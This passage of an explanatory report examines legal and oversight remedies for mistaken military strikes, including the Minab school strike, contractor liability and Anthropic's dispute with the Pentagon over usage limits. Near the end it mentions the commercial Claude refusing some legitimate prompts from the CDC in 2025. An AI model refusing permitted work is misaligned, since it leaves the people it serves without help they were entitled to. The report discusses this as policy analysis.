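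People harmed by a military strike could ask a court to declare it unlawful instead of awarding money. They would face the political question doctrine, under which courts refuse to decide matters the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the links and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because deciding it would have meant judging the president's reasons for the attack.

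In 2017, the same court applied that ruling to an August 2012 drone strike in Yemen that killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who preached against al-Qaeda, and a relative who was a policeman. The family wanted only a declaration that the strike was illegal. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal, but wrote separately that congressional oversight of such strikes was "a joke".

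A case that survives these doctrines can still fail because of the state secrets privilege. The head of a department formally claims that disclosing certain evidence would endanger national security. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is excluded, and sometimes the whole case is dismissed. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows of men killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and the justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public about half a century later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

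Two journalists who sued the government in 2017 also needed evidence it held before they could use the courts to request that evidence. Ahmad Zaidan, who was named in the SKYNET slides, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American, wanted to get off a list of people the government allegedly planned to kill. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claims because the slides didn't show that he was on any such list. Kareem had described five attacks in Syria that narrowly missed him, so his claims went forward until the government invoked state secrets. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed them for a different reason, that he hadn't plausibly shown the United States was behind the attacks.

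### Suing the contractor

Contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity, as the US Supreme Court made clearer in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. Lower courts threw the case out because it arose from combat.

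The Supreme Court reinstated the lawsuit against Fluor by six votes to three. A contractor is protected when the government directed the conduct at issue, but the Army had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's lax supervision. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without establishing that Fluor is liable.

Equipment makers have a separate defense, established in the 1988 case *Boyle v. United Technologies*. It applies if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about. A company that built targeting software to an approved threshold would have a good defense if it disclosed the error rate, but not if it hid bad test results. The defense generally doesn't cover stock products, so the maker of an off-the-shelf language model could be more exposed to liability than a company that built a model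 to military order.

*Boyle* also gives the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies the cooling capacity and leaves the construction to the manufacturer, state law can still require a safety feature. The Minab parents might argue that a check for stale data was such a feature and that nothing in the contract prevented Palantir from including it. Palantir would probably reply that the military itself decided to strike, and that *Hencely* still protects that kind of decision. That reply looks strong, particularly if the contract assigned data checks to someone else.

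Hencely also had evidence that the parents lack, because the Army had investigated the bombing and found Fluor primarily responsible. The findings in the Minab case are unpublished. A contractor in that case might also need secret documents to defend itself. The dissenting justices in Hencely's case warned that Fluor could demand sensitive records and question commanders. In a targeting case, the government could respond to such demands by invoking state secrets. An appeals court relied on that ground in 2010 when it dismissed a suit against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to places where they were tortured.

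Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are reconsidering their risks and prices. Congress could still restore the broader immunity, as it did for contractors in atomic weapons tests, or restrict it further, according to *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) by CRS, the research service that advises Congress.

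### Two European courts

The bin Ali Jaber family's case also reached Germany, because the American air base at Ramstein relays data for drone operations. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from drone strikes. The duty arises only when there is a sufficient connection to German authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The court found no such danger and rejected the complaint. That test is hard to meet with one mistaken strike, and the records that might reveal a pattern are American and mostly classified.

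A Dutch court was more willing to hold gaps in the evidence against the government. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled farmhouse in Chora, Afghanistan, and killed relatives of the people who later sued. In 2022 the district court in The Hague held the state liable because the government had not adequately explained why it considered the building a military target. If an American court took that approach to Minab, the Pentagon would have to disclose enough of the target file to justify the strike or lose the case. Under that rule, a government might sometimes pay damages for a lawful strike rather than reveal the informant whose information justified it.

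### What legislators and auditors can see

Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance, although their staff need one. But a committee depends on the Pentagon to deliver the documents. If the Pentagon refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, which takes a long time to enforce, or withhold funding.

In June 2026, some senators sought to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation of the Minab strike (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Congress had used the same tactic in December 2025 to get videos of strikes on boats. On July 13, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the Minab investigation to be disclosed within a week (Reuters, *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded*, 2026), but did not get it.

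In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Minab school report would stay unpublished until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan account of a Bloomberg story. The motive is unproven, but voters went to the polls without the findings.

The Pentagon's inspector general has investigators with security clearances and broad access to records. However, the defense secretary can legally stop an inquiry that touches sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mostly audits programs, not individual strikes. In 2020 it had already criticized the database behind the Minab error, but it couldn't make anyone fix the problem.

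Recent defense authorization acts have added reporting duties on AI, but mainly for autonomous weapons. The fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its senior review of such weapons. Neither duty would normally cover Maven, because a person approves each strike. The Senate's draft of the next act would come closer to covering it, with a database of failures and near misses.

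### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

A vendor can write limits on military use into its contract. Anthropic's limits included bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

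On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had imposed it under two laws.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
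|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model | It shapes each new version through training |
| Reason for the label | Retaliation for criticizing the government | Refusal of an essential contract term |
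| Result | Label set aside | Label upheld, 2–1 |

The table draws on the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and, for the appeals ruling, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, but its own ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Clearinghouse litigation database, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case and that the request was pending in mid-November.

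Other companies accepted broader terms. A January memorandum from Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement allows all lawful purposes but bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it can loosen the limit without renegotiating the contract. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety software running and involve staff with security clearances, which could let it see more than Anthropic did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

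### Whether a contract can restrain a hidden use

The California court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company couldn't see the military's prompts or enforce the limits technically. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. It would have learned of a violation only from a leak, a journalist or someone in the military.

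A penalty deters a breach if the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the user gains. Suppose losing Claude would cost the military the equivalent of $200 million, and a breach had a 1% chance of being discovered. The expected penalty would be $2 million, which is a small sum in a war.

Asking how the military uses its products can also be risky for a vendor. After the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. The episode may discourage other vendors from asking.

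An unenforceable clause can still have some effect. Most officials try to follow contracts, military lawyers read them, and a whistleblower can cite them. The Pentagon's effort to remove the two limits suggests it expected them to matter.

A vendor could instead train its model to refuse forbidden tasks, which works without anyone monitoring its use. But a model usually can't distinguish requests that serve a lawful strike from those that serve an unlawful one or an exercise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A refusal during an attack could get soldiers killed. An audit seems more promising. An inspector general could read the risk scores the software already records and tell the vendor only whether the military had followed the terms.

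Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented a false positive like Minab. Both were in force at the time, but neither covered software whose targets an officer approves, so the military could comply with both and still bomb the wrong building.

### Why the Pentagon wants the last word

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the company could have delayed a military operation. The appeals court's majority took a similar view to the Pentagon's. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that "it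 is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

This is a strong argument against giving a supplier a veto over individual operations, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that states its terms in advance and offers to help the customer switch to a competitor, as Anthropic did. The California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose any vendor but objected to the sanctions that followed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals case, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

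The democratic argument also assumes that voters and legislators can find out what their government did, so the delay in publishing the Minab findings weakens that argument.

### Remedies that keep the secrets

An independent panel with security clearances could examine the evidence and publish its conclusions. The Netherlands set one up after its aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, causing an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The panel reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had depended heavily on American intelligence. Later that year, the defense ministry found video of the attack that it had believed lost. A panel for Minab would therefore need the power to secure target files and logs immediately, and a publication date set by law. With both, it could have told Congress before the elections whether anyone saw a warning about the school.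 The panel would do less for the victims if the Pentagon could ignore its recommendations, as it could ignore the GAO's.

Closed court procedures let a judge use evidence that one side never sees. Britain has allowed them in civil cases since 2013. A cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded person, but normally can't discuss the case with that person after reading the secret material. In Kareem's case, a judge could have checked privately whether the United States had targeted him, but letting the case continue might have revealed the answer to him. A closed courtroom would not have helped the bin Ali Jaber family either, because the judges dismissed their case on the ground that courts should not decide it, before any secret evidence came up.

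A summary can often replace the document. In *Reynolds*, the Air Force could have given the widows an account of the maintenance failures without describing the equipment. For Minab, one page could state when someone last checked the database entry, whether the platform displayed a warning, what rank of officer approved the target and whether Maven had ranked it. None of this would reveal a satellite's capabilities or an informant's name. But the agency at fault would probably write the summary, so a judge or inspector general would have to compare it with the original.

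Fast incident reporting might have saved a life in 2003. A Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado, and eleven days later another shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18. A classified alert to every battery within two days of the first incident could have warned crews not to trust the software's identification of targets and led commanders to restrict automatic fire. The alert might not have prevented the second shootdown, since the software mistook the two aircraft for different kinds of missile and the second crew didn't mean to fire. Such alerts can reach the people who could repeat the mistake without being made public.

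Payments without an admission of fault avoid most of these disputes, because the family doesn't have to prove a violation. In September 2015 a coalition strike on two homes in Mosul killed Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Planners had mistaken the homes for an Islamic State car-bomb site. The US military offered him $15,000, which he refused. The Netherlands, whose aircraft had dropped the bombs, later paid him about €1 million, according to Dutch media. A 2019 US law authorized up to $3 million a year for such payments. Even if Iranians were eligible, a full year's money would come to about $19,000 for each of the 156 dead on Iran's official list.

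A family can also receive money without learning what happened. The bin Ali Jaber family says a Yemeni security official gave one of them a bag of $100,000 in U.S. bills and would not put in writing where it came from. The family continued its lawsuit.
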